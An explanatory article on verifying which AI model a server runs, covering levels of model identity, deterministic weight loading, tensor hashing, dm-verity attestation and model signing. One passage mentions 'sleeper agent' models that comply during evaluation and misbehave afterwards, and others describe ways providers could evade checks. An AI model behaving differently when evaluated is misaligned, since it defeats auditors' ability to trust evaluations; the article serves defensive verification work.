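# Verifying Which Neural Network Is Running: Reproducible Model Loading and Semantic Hashing of Weights

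## What it means for two models to be the same

Verifying which neural network is running means checking a claim such as "this server answers with model M" without being able to look inside the server. Most people use large AI models through such servers, sending text over a network to a company's machines, which run the model and send text back. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes the simplest way this can go wrong. An auditor correctly certifies that a model has some property, but the provider then deploys a different model, and users cannot tell.

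A provider may have mundane reasons for substituting one model for another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that smaller models and compressed copies cost less to run, and that a busy service may send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. It is hard to know how often this happens. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints of three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go. Eleven of the 24 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers. The test is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat a match with some other model as support for substitution, not proof. Shadow APIs are also an opaque part of the market, so the figure is a poor guide to established providers.

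Before anyone can check whether a server is running the audited model, somebody has to decide what counts as the same model. The obvious check is to publish a digest of the audited model and have the server show that its copy has the same digest. This requires the bytes to be identical, but a server may change a model's bytes while loading it, and two networks with different bytes may compute the same function. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of model properties and verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems.

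### The parts and the tools

Weights are the numbers a network learned in training. They sit in arrays called tensors, each with a name, a shape and a number format. A checkpoint is the file or set of files that stores them. Checkpoints of large models are very large. The one for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 594 gigabytes, according to the article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

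The prover is the party that runs a model and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) uses these terms for states that have signed an agreement on AI, but the terms apply equally well to a cloud company and its customer.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest, and flipping a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest. Preimage resistance means that nobody who has only a digest can feasibly find an input that produces it; for an ideal 256-bit hash, the search takes about 2^256 attempts. Finding a second model that matches the digest of a given model takes about as many. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find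 two different inputs with the same digest. Here the attacker chooses both inputs, which reduces the work to about 2^128 attempts, still infeasible. A dishonest provider is this kind of attacker, since it can prepare a harmless model for the auditor and another for the users before anyone has computed a digest.

A Merkle tree extends hashing to files too big to read in one go. To build one, a program splits the 594 gigabytes into about 145 million blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this with the results until one digest, the root, remains. A change to any block changes the root. A verifier who holds only the root can check a single block with 28 further digests, one for each level of the tree, without reading the rest of the file.

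Attestation is a signed, hardware-backed report of what software and settings a machine started with. Aguirre and Millet build theirs on the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found on the motherboards of most servers. While the machine boots, the module collects hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and critical system files, so a modified component produces a different value. The report covers only what the machine measured, so if no step of the startup hashed the weights, the attestation provides no evidence about them.

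A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. This protection depends on the chip maker's design and keys. With a TEE and an attestation, a remote verifier can learn which program is running, and that program can hash the weights it loads.

### Four levels of identity

In the strictest sense, two models are the same if their files contain identical bytes. An ordinary hash of a checkpoint tests only this. Renaming the file doesn't change the digest, but saving the same numbers in another file format gives an entirely different one, even though the network is unchanged.

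A slightly looser standard treats two models as the same if their tensors have the same values. A check at this level hashes the name, shape, number format and contents of each tensor in a fixed order and ignores how the file packs them. The hash therefore stays the same when a model is converted to another file format at the same precision. The separation between files and tensors also creates a security problem, because a program can check one file and then load tensors from another. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader that prevents this by comparing the file names with an approved list, hashing each file's bytes in memory, and building the tensors from those same bytes without reopening the file.

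Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the tensor values but not the function the network computes. If two neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, the next layer receives the same sums as before. At the third level, two models are the same if they compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input. A language model outputs a probability for each possible response, so Cai and colleagues write the condition as P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x that a user might send, where y is the response, "spec" marks the advertised model and "actual" marks whatever the server runs.

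On real machines the equation holds only roughly, because processors round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for clients to audit training and inference by recomputing parts of them. Because of this rounding, it uses two tests. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recorded data. For recomputed numbers, the client measures the relative error between the original and recomputed results and accepts anything below a threshold that depends on the number format.

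A model's function also depends on the code that runs the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), and the settings for picking each next word. Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores its users reported to wrong word-picking settings. It then tested outside companies that host its openly published weights and, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, found widespread differences from its own service. Moonshot competes with those hosts, so its findings call for some caution, though it has published most of its tests. The programmer Simon Willison blames most labs' practice of releasing weights with loose instructions for one platform and leaving compression and format conversion to others.

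The fourth level is shared ancestry, which means that one model was derived from the other by changing its weights, or that both were derived from a common parent. Several routine operations produce models related in this way.

Quantisation stores weights or activations (the intermediate values a network computes) with fewer bits. With a step of 0.02, the weights 0.137 and 0.143 both become 7 × 0.02 = 0.14, and nobody can recover the originals from 0.14. The model's behaviour often barely changes. In *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a copy of a later Moonshot model, the uploader converted 247,296 of the 249,694 weight tensors from one 4-bit format to another. By the uploader's own figures, the copy's scores on four benchmarks are within two standard errors of the original's, but an average score cannot show that the two copies agree on any particular question.

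Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data. It may change behaviour a great deal while shifting the weights only slightly. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers that seem to contribute little.

Distillation makes it hard to say whether one model descends from another. It trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can imitate the teacher without inheriting any of its weights, and may have a different architecture. Whether it counts as a descendant depends on whether descent means inheriting weights or knowledge. Inherited knowledge is very hard to check for. Harack and colleagues note that distillation through training data can use ordinary algorithms and ordinary amounts of computing, and they think tracing all such data back to its source is probably infeasible.

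| Change | Same file bytes | Same tensor values | Same function | Same ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the format at equal precision | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reordering neurons | No | No | Yes, up to rounding | Yes |
| Quantising | No | No | Close, rarely equal | Yes |
| Pruning | No | No | Close if light | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | No, by intent | Yes |
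| Distilling | No | No | Imitated | Only if descent of knowledge counts |

If the code and settings stay fixed, each of the first three levels implies the next, so equal bytes give equal values and equal values give the same function. Ancestry falls outside this sequence. A fine-tuned model shares ancestry with the original but computes a different function, and two networks from separate training runs could in principle agree on every input without a common ancestor.

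### Which level a use needs

A provider needs one of the first two levels to show that users get the audited model. Sampling the model's behaviour is not enough, because someone who alters the weights can make the model behave differently only on inputs that the auditor never tries. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that complied during evaluation and misbehaved afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify agreements about AI development suggests that a verifier might accept an evaluation only if the code and weights inside a TEE can be verified to match those used in training or deployment.

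A failed hash check does not show what caused the mismatch. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that the cause may be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or faulty checking software. If harmless mismatches are common, a verifier who tolerates them can miss cheating, and one who treats each as a violation will wreck the agreement with false alarms. Exact identity is therefore a useful standard only where honest machines reliably reproduce the expected digest.

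Detecting silent quantisation requires comparing tensor values, or checking function with a tight tolerance, but people disagree about whether quantising should count as a change. Cai and colleagues class an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitute, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) includes a 4-bit copy among the substitutions an audit should catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), a later audit method, groups services that advertise 8-bit weights or state no precision with its plain honest providers, and separates only the 4-bit services because of their precision. Under its definition, a service is honest if the claimed model could have produced its answers under at least one of a list of legitimate setups, which vary in temperature (how much randomness goes into each word choice), repetition penalty and default instructions. An undisclosed 8-bit copy can therefore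 be a substitute by one definition and the genuine model by another. Most such cases would be settled by a contract that names the precision as well as the model.

An international agreement might let governed data centres run only permitted models. This is one of the goals of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, MIRI's design for verifying AI computation between parties with little trust. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would store an identifier for each model along with its maker, its evaluations and the computing power behind it. The hardware would keep a dated record of every model loaded into its memory. They concede that barring all unknown models may prove impractical or undesirable because people use open ones so widely. The check also has to identify the model that the machines actually use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*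 (2025) warns that a cluster's real models could be encoded in inputs that look benign.

A list of permitted models needs to identify each model exactly. If fine-tuned models inherited their parent's permission, anyone could fine-tune a permitted model to do what its evaluation had ruled out, and then run it. Exact matching is inconvenient because each quantised copy needs its own entry. For a list of banned models, ancestry is the useful test, and a check on exact bytes is nearly worthless because changing one weight evades it.

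A model owner looking for unlicensed copies is in a similar position. Whoever took the weights can save them in a new format, shuffle the neurons, quantise and fine-tune, and each step costs little compared with training a large model from scratch. After all these changes, the copy and the original share only their ancestry. Those who openly publish derived models usually declare this ancestry, as QuantTrio does by naming Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the base model of *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. An infringer can leave that label out, so the evidence has to come from the weights or the model's behaviour.

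### Two descriptive names

"Reproducible model loading", or deterministic loading, means that the same checkpoint, settings and software always produce the same bytes in memory. A verifier can then repeat the load, compute the digest an honest server must have, and reject any other. This extends the first two levels of identity from the file on disk to the running machine. "Semantic hashing of weights" is meant to cover the other two levels with a digest that depends on a network's function or ancestry rather than its exact bytes. Both terms are descriptions, with no standard or agreed algorithm behind them.

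The term "semantic hashing" also has an older meaning. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used it in *Semantic Hashing* (2007) for a method of finding similar documents. They trained a neural network to turn a document's word counts into a short binary code, for example 32 bits long, and used the code as a memory address. Documents with similar content landed at nearby addresses, so a search only had to look at codes that differed from the query's code in a few bits. With 32 bits, there are 529 addresses within two bits of any given one, however large the collection. In *Spectral Hashing* (2008), Weiss, Torralba and Fergus wrote more generally that the Hamming distance between two codes (the number of bits in which they differ) should reflect how similar the items are in meaning.

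That is close to the opposite of a cryptographic hash, where the slightest change to the input produces a very different digest. Semantic hashing also comes from a setting with no adversary, because nobody gained anything by forging the address of a news story. Applying it to weights requires choosing which kind of similarity the distance should track, and there is no standard for that choice. The word "fingerprint" has no settled meaning either. Harack and colleagues use it for an identifier that hardware could record for every model it loads, while Zhang and colleagues use it for a pattern in a model's answers.

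## How loading changes the bytes of a model

A published digest of a checkpoint is a hash of a file on disk, but a server computes with arrays in GPU memory. The loader, the part of the serving software that moves weights from disk to GPU memory, rarely copies the file unchanged. It may round the numbers, combine several tensors into one, split tensors across GPUs and reorder the values. A hash of GPU memory will therefore usually differ from a hash of the file, even when the provider is honest.

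A verifier who knows a server's configuration can still work out the right hash in advance if loading is deterministic, meaning that the same configuration gives the same bytes on every run. The bytes may differ between configurations. For example, a server with two GPUs may produce different bytes from a server with four, even though each produces the same bytes at every restart.

### Reading the file

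Older PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* notes that bad actors could use these to run arbitrary code. Such code could also undermine verification by building different weights depending on the clock or the machine's name, so the same file could load as different tensors even though its digest is unchanged. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such code by default.

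Safetensors, the format that has largely replaced pickle, contains no code. According to its documentation on docs.rs, a file starts with eight bytes giving the length of a header, followed by the header itself, which lists each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions, and then the numbers. An older version of the documentation also specifies the byte order and that matrices are stored row by row without gaps. For a valid file and a correct parser, the file alone determines the tensors. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the safetensors library did not check tensor positions against the total size of the data, and two programs might handle a malformed file whose positions don't match that size differently.

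Many different safetensors files can hold the same tensors. The header can contain free-form notes and end in any number of spaces, and the tensors may come in any order. None of this affects the network, but adding one space changes the file's digest.

Tied weights also need a rule. Many language models use a single matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score candidates for the next token. Depending on settings and software version, a file may store that matrix once or twice, and the loader may keep one copy under two names or make a second copy. If a file stores two copies that disagree, the loader also has to choose between them.

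### Changing the numbers

Loaders often cast weights to another number format. *Orbax* (2026) describes a checkpoint library for the JAX framework in which the running program supplies a template for the loaded arrays. The template can specify lower precision than the file uses, and the loaded bytes then depend on both the target format and the rounding rule.

Converting a 32-bit weight to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can produce different bytes depending on the rounding rule. Bfloat16 keeps the same range but has only seven binary digits after the point, so its next value above 1.0 is 1 + 2^-7 = 1.0078125. A weight of 1.005 (3F80A3D7 in hexadecimal) lies above the midpoint between those two values, 1.00390625, so rounding to nearest gives 1.0078125 (3F81). Truncation drops the lower 16 bits and gives 1.0 (3F80). The two results differ in a single bit, so their digests differ. Both rules are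 deterministic, so a verifier only has to know which one the loader applied. Stochastic rounding, a method from training that rounds up or down at random, would give 1.0078125 with probability 0.64, and reproducing its result would also require the random seed.

Casting to fewer bits also loses information. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-DTE*, studied how to send updated weights from training machines, which keep 32-bit values, to inference machines that use bfloat16. In the two models they tested, fewer than 2% of the bfloat16 values changed between consecutive versions, partly because many updates were too small to change the rounded value. Different 32-bit checkpoints can therefore produce identical bfloat16 weights in memory. A matching memory hash confirms which numbers the server computes with, but not which 32-bit file they came from.

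Casting weights to a wider format changes their bytes without losing information. *The Ingestion Tax* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup for running Kimi K3 on a laptop-class chip. The setup widened 8-bit weights to 32-bit numbers while copying them. Every 8-bit value fits exactly into the wider format, but the copy takes four times as many bytes.

Loading may also involve arithmetic with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a finished model. The common kind, LoRA, stores two thin matrices A and B and replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where s is a scale factor. A server can keep the adapter separate, which leaves the base model's bytes unchanged, or merge it into W, which changes them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes a frozen base model and its adapter into one digest, once at startup, and a verifier compares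 the result with an expected digest.

If the server merges adapters into the weights, the result depends on the order and precision of the additions. Suppose two adapters each add 0.003 to a bfloat16 weight of 1.0. Merging them one at a time leaves the weight at 1.0, because 1.003 rounds back to 1.0 each time. Adding the two changes together first gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078125. Each entry of the product BA is also a long sum, and its last digits depend on the order in which the GPU adds the terms. Most GPU programs (kernels) use a fixed order for a given version and chip, but some add results from parallel threads as the threads finish, so the merged weights can vary between runs.

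The best evidence on quantisation comes from *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). It studies GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's common low-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a low-bit code for each weight and a scale for each block. The quantiser searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and a tiny numerical difference can make it choose a different scale, which changes the stored bytes. Publishers usually quantise GGUF files ahead of time, but a loader that quantises at startup does the same kind of calculation and has the same problem.

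Compilers introduce such differences. Many processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and compilers differ in whether they use it. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0 if the processor rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the quantised files in four popular repositories whose publishers described how they had made them. Following those descriptions, they reproduced none of the files in the widely used Q4_K_M format. When they also supplied the compiler's setting for combined instructions and, for some architectures, the choice of format for each tensor, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on Intel-type processors and five of eight on ARM. Recomputing the calibration data, which the quantiser uses to identify the most important weights, did not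 give a match, so a publisher has to supply the original. One compiler setting, which is not llama.cpp's default, produced identical files on every platform they tested and worsened the model's prediction score by only 0.06%. Quantisation thus looks deterministic in practice, but its result depends on build details that hardly anyone records.

The result can also depend on whether the loader quantises a tensor before or after splitting it. Suppose an 8-bit scheme sets its step to the largest weight divided by 127, and the largest weight is 1.27 in the first half of a tensor and 0.635 in the second. If the loader quantises the whole tensor, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.333 in the second half becomes 0.33. If it splits the tensor first, the step for the second half is 0.005, and the same weight becomes 0.335.

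### Moving the numbers

The other steps mostly change where the weights are stored, without changing their numerical values. In an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, three matrices compute "queries", "keys" and "values". One large multiplication runs faster than three small ones, so software often stacks the matrices into a single fused tensor.

An appendix to *AREAL-DTE* works through a common training layout. The layer has h_q query heads (parallel units, each with its own rows of the query matrix) and h_kv key and value heads, and each key head serves g = h_q / h_kv query heads. For each j from 0 to h_kv − 1, the fused tensor holds the rows

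Q_{jg}, …, Q_{(j+1)g−1}, K_j, V_j.

For example, a tiny layer might have four query heads, two key heads and two value heads, each with one row of two numbers. Its query matrix holds the numbers 1 to 8, its key matrix 9 to 12 and its value matrix 13 to 16.

| Layout | Numbers in memory order |
|---|---|
| Three separate tensors | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8, then 9 10 11 12, then 13 14 15 16 |
| Fused, on one GPU | 1 2 3 4 9 10 13 14 5 6 7 8 11 12 15 16 |
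| Fused and split, first GPU | 1 2 3 4 9 10 13 14 |
| Fused and split, second GPU | 5 6 7 8 11 12 15 16 |

Each layout contains the same sixteen numbers and the layer computes the same function, but hashing the fused tensor gives a different digest from hashing the separate tensors in sequence, and each GPU's half has its own digest. Another engine might stack all queries, then all keys, then all values. On one GPU, its memory would hold the numbers 1 to 16 in order, but after a split by heads across two GPUs, it would match the table exactly. Two engines can therefore produce identical bytes in one configuration and different bytes in another.

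Large models need several GPUs, and each holds only part of most tensors. Engines commonly split the query, key and value matrices by rows and the layer's output matrix by columns, so with two GPUs, each gets half of every row of the output matrix. The saved file does not determine the split. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a loader that looks up the saved pieces in a shared index and cuts them to fit the new arrangement. The settings determine what each piece contains, but the physical GPU that receives it may change between runs, so a hash should identify each piece by its logical number rather than by its GPU.

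Splitting a model across GPUs can make its total size in memory larger than the file. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for loading models quickly, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 805 gigabytes on disk and 217 gigabytes on each of four GPUs, or 868 in all. Most of the model consists of "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process any given token. The loader divides the experts among the GPUs but copies the remaining weights in full to every GPU. The kernels also need a layout that is less compact than the file's.

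Padding adds bytes that were never in the checkpoint. Kernels tend to run fastest when matrix dimensions are multiples of a number such as 128, so an engine may extend GPT-2's vocabulary matrix from 50,257 rows to 50,304, the next multiple of 128. The padding is predictable if the loader fills the 47 extra rows with zeros. If the loader only allocates memory for them, they may contain data left by an earlier program, and their bytes can vary between runs even though the model never uses them.

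Repacking rearranges quantised weights into the order a particular kernel reads them in. Two 4-bit codes share a byte, so repacking can change the bytes' values as well as their order. For example, packing the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 in neighbouring pairs gives the hexadecimal bytes 21 and 43. Pairing the first code with the third and the second with the fourth, as another kernel may require, gives 31 and 42. The kernel, its version and the GPU model normally determine the layout. An engine that times several kernels at startup and keeps the fastest may use different layouts in different runs.

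Finally, the loader has to choose where in memory to put each tensor. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes ways to authenticate models on GPUs, observes that each tensor sits in one unbroken block but the layers are scattered across memory. The addresses may change each time the program starts. FlashBoot instead reserves one large region and gives each tensor a fixed offset inside it. It rounds the region's size up to a multiple that the hardware requires, and every machine rounds the same way.

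Some systems avoid most of this work at startup. FlashBoot splits, quantises and repacks the weights once, offline, so each load only moves the finished bytes. It was built for speed, and on one machine it cut the loading time of the smaller DeepSeek model from 20.1 seconds to 0.4. A verifier could also check the prepared image once and expect the same bytes from every later load. Si and colleagues go further and let the GPU read the file's own bytes in place in system memory. This works well only when the GPU has fast direct access to that memory. Over the standard PCIe connection to a separate graphics card, it was 39 times slower.

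### The load function and its manifest

Deterministic loading amounts to the claim that one can write

memory = L(checkpoint, manifest),

where L is the loading procedure and the manifest is a record of everything else that affects the result. "Memory" here means a list, for each GPU, of named byte ranges at fixed offsets, so that physical addresses don't count. To compute the expected hash, the verifier needs a copy of the weights to run L on, so with a secret model either the auditor or some other trusted party has to do it.

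Liu and Tsai give a precise test of whether a record is complete, which they apply to quantised files. A record passes if the procedure has only one possible output across all the environments the record allows. Comparing hashes works only if this condition holds. It can be met by recording the environment in enough detail to replicate it, or by choosing settings that make every allowed environment produce the same output, as their compiler setting did on the platforms they tried.

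For the steps above, a manifest would have to contain:

- the digest of every input file, including adapters and calibration data;
- the loader's version and build, with its compiler, floating-point settings and processor instruction set;
- the engine's name for each tensor, and the rule for tied weights;
- each tensor's number format before and after loading, and the rounding rule;
- the scale, order and precision of any adapter merge, and the kernel that does it;
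- the quantisation recipe for each tensor, and whether it comes before or after splitting;
- the order of fused parts, the number of GPUs and the part that each one holds;
- the size of any padding and the value that fills it;
- the kernels that will read the weights, their packed layouts and the GPU model;
- each tensor's offset, shape and stride (the spacing between its elements) in memory.

FlashBoot already uses the last of these items to define every parameter, as a view with a given shape, stride and offset into one buffer. The same fixed record would help with cryptographic proofs of inference, which may begin by registering a commitment to the weights, as in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

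A complete manifest does not make the model safe. A provider who writes the manifest may name a harmful adapter in it, and L will load that adapter faithfully. Liu and Tsai similarly point out that binding a calibration file into the record shows which file the quantiser used, but not whether the file is benign. They also exclude attacks that craft full-precision weights so that honest quantisation produces a bad model. An auditor who approves only the full-precision checkpoint could miss such an attack, which is a good reason to evaluate the model in the form the server will run.

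Liu and Tsai tested whether a verifier could use a partial manifest and tolerate small differences, and concluded that it should demand an exact match. Using quantised files, they measured how much the weights vary between honest builds and then looked for tampering above that level. The test could miss random edits to up to about 0.2% of the weights because they fell within the honest variation, and it failed to detect a targeted edit to the embedding matrix.

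### Hashing named tensors

Signing tools usually work on files. The model-signing project of the OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, accepts models in any format and signs the hashes of the released files. Several smaller tools hash the tensors instead.

*safemodels* is a Python library on PyPI whose own description calls it a thought experiment and a proof of concept. Its example loads the GPT-2 weights from a safetensors file and from a pickle file and gets the same hash both times. However, the hash depends on the library's version. For GPT-2, version 0.2.0 gives 40 hexadecimal digits, while the PyPI page for version 0.1.0 shows a 20-digit decimal number that fits into 64 bits. A hash is therefore of little use without the name and version of the method that produced it.

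The llama.cpp project has its own hashing tool, and Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (May 2026), a manual page, shows that it is still distributed. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, the tool hashes each tensor separately and then the whole model, and editing the file's metadata doesn't change the result. It can also save the hashes in a list and check a file against them later. The default hash is fast but not cryptographic, so SHA-256 is the safer option when tampering is a concern.

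In Debian's copy of *gguf-hash.cpp*, the whole-model digest covers the raw bytes of the tensors in file order, but not their names, shapes or number formats. Reordering the tensors therefore changes the digest even though the model is the same. Someone could also swap the names of two tensors of equal shape without moving their data, which would change what the network computes but not the whole-model digest. The separate digests would expose the swap, because the saved list pairs each one with its tensor's name. That list also includes the file's name, so the tool finds no matching entries if the file is renamed.

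The `gguf-checksum` script, listed by Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*, sorts the fields before hashing so that their order doesn't affect the result. A script by Interpause (2023), in *PyTorch Tensor and Model Weights Deterministic Hexdigest*, also sorts tensors by name, but then tries to remove the effect of rounding errors by rescaling each tensor to the range from 0 to 255 and converting the values to integers. Doubling every weight in a tensor leaves the rescaled values unchanged, so the digest stays the same even though the network may behave quite differently.

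A sound tensor hash, which sorts the tensors by name and covers their labels as well as their contents, can also still match after fusing and splitting if the verifier first undoes them. Peng and colleagues undo these steps for a different purpose. Their converter gathers the pieces from the training GPUs, unpacks the fused tensors and restores the separate named ones before comparing versions. Undoing a step requires knowing its exact layout, and no procedure can recover the digits that a cast discards.

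| Step | What fixes the result | Does a sound tensor hash still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing safetensors | The file alone | Yes |
| Parsing pickle | The file and software, unless its code consults the machine | Yes, if the tensors are the same |
| Editing metadata or tensor order | The file alone | Yes |
| Casting | Settings and software | No, if any value or format changes |
| Tying weights | Settings and software | Only with a rule for duplicates |
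| Merging an adapter | Settings, software and GPU; may vary between runs | No |
| Quantising at load | Settings and build environment | No |
| Fusing | Settings and software | After undoing it |
| Splitting | Settings, including the number of GPUs | After undoing it |
| Padding | Settings; unfilled bytes may vary between runs | After removing it |
| Repacking | Kernel and GPU; may vary if the engine picks by timing | After undoing it, if the layout is known |
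| Allocating memory | Addresses may vary between runs | Yes |

### Obstacles in practice

No standard manifest exists, and publishers' current practice falls far short of an informal one. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded the build environment, and only 19 stated the llama.cpp release. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so publishers would have to record it elsewhere. Proposed standards cover only some of the information needed. One draft submitted to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, records hashes of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantising program. But a verifier on another platform cannot learn from a program's hash how to build an equivalent program. In Liu and Tsai's account, the closest thing to a working manifest is ggufpacker, a tool that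 packages the inputs to quantisation so that other machines can repeat it bit for bit.

Version changes are harder to handle, because serving software changes constantly and any release may alter a rounding rule or a layout. Liu and Tsai could not rebuild the files from one older llama.cpp release, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. A verifier would have to archive each approved loader with its compiler and libraries, and compute new digests after every update. Liu and Tsai report that the Linux distribution Debian took a decade to make more than 96% of its packages reproducible in this sense. This suggests that the task is laborious but feasible for open software.

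If a chip maker keeps its kernels closed and does not document how its library packs weights, a verifier cannot write an independent version of L or reverse the packing to recover the named tensors. The verifier can still run the vendor's own program and compare the outputs. This would catch a provider who loaded other weights, but the verifier would have to trust a program it cannot inspect.

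## Proving which files a server read

A verifier who can compute what a given checkpoint should look like in memory still needs evidence that the server loaded that checkpoint. Attestation measures a machine as it starts, so it does not cover the weights, which a server reads from disk only after it has booted.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a commercial service that runs models inside TEEs, shows what an attestation typically covers. It lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, inference program and container policy, and of the GPU's firmware and driver, but not of the weights.

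Tinfoil (2026), another company that serves models from TEEs, closes the gap by extending the start-up measurement to cover the expected hash of the weights and the code that compares the weights with that hash whenever the machine reads them. The report still records only start-up, but it now describes a machine that cannot read any other data from its model disk. Tinfoil has published the source code for the tool, which it calls Modelwrap.

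### Modelwrap step by step

Modelwrap takes a Hugging Face model and a commit, which identifies one exact version of the model's files. The commit is necessary because a publisher can replace the files under the same model name. The tool downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and puts the directory into a standard form, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result. It then packs the directory into a disk image using EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. A different release of the packing software might arrange the same files differently, so a verifier should use the same release as the provider.

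A standard Linux utility then builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4,096-byte blocks. One block has room for 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so this tree branches 128 ways instead of two. Each layer is 1/128 the size of the layer below it, and the tree as a whole adds

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

to the size of the image. This agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. For Kimi K2, whose image takes up 554 gigabytes, the tree needs about 4.4 gigabytes, and the path from any block of weights to the root passes through only four blocks of hashes.

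The root goes on the kernel command line, a line of settings that Linux receives when it boots. The hardware measures this line along with the startup software, so the attestation covers the root before the machine reads any weights.

The serving program, vLLM in Tinfoil's case, reads the weights from disk when it starts to load the model. A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity handles each read. It fetches the block, hashes it, follows the tree upwards and compares the result with the root from the command line. vLLM receives the data if the two match and a read error otherwise. Because the kernel does the checking, vLLM needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system files in the same way since 2013.

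If the machine's owner tries to serve a different model by changing a block on the disk, reading that block fails. Recomputing the whole tree to fit the new data produces a root that doesn't match the one on the command line. Editing the command line, or booting a kernel without dm-verity, changes the attestation, and the client can refuse to connect.

Tinfoil measured the performance figures itself, and it sells the service they describe. Building an image took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2, but a provider has to do this only once per version. Slower loading is the bigger drawback. On fast solid-state drives, reading the files with nothing already in memory took about 80% longer with verification than without it. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to shorten this delay, because it says that release's version of dm-verity reads about 35% faster in this situation.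 dm-verity does nothing once the weights are in GPU memory, so it doesn't slow the model's answers, but it also doesn't protect the copy of the weights that produces them.

For a public model, anyone can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and compare roots. But the download is 554 gigabytes, so most users will have to rely on someone else's computation. For a private model, the owner builds the image and users see only the root. If the root hasn't changed, they know they are getting the same model as yesterday. They can know it is the audited model only if the auditor had access to the weights and published the root it computed from them.

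### Signatures on released files

Signing a model is simpler and far more common than attesting it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which a separate signature file lists every file of a model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The list can include the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights. A publisher may sign with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key.

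The developers recommend a fourth option, Sigstore, which doesn't require publishers to keep a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system obtains a certificate that is tied to the identity of a developer or an automated job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and the certificate, so an insider cannot secretly release a model in the company's name.

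The tools are still young. Sigstore's Python library *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, is labelled "alpha". In July 2026 the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said in OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that version 1.2 would follow soon. Some large publishers already use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac says that Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has a library that generates a signature when a user uploads a model.

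Modelwrap compares a download with Hugging Face's checksums, which confirms only that it matches the copy on the site. Unlike a signature, this doesn't show who published the file. According to Maruseac, several accounts on Hugging Face appear to publish Meta's Llama models, and some belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. Modelwrap would package an impostor's model and produce a valid root for it.

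A signature cannot show that a running server uses a particular file. It remains valid even if the server never opens the file, and a remote user cannot see whether anyone checked it. Tinfoil also objects that, in its threat model, a malicious hypervisor (the host software that manages virtual machines) can supply the genuine bytes while the server checks the signature and different bytes when the server loads the model.

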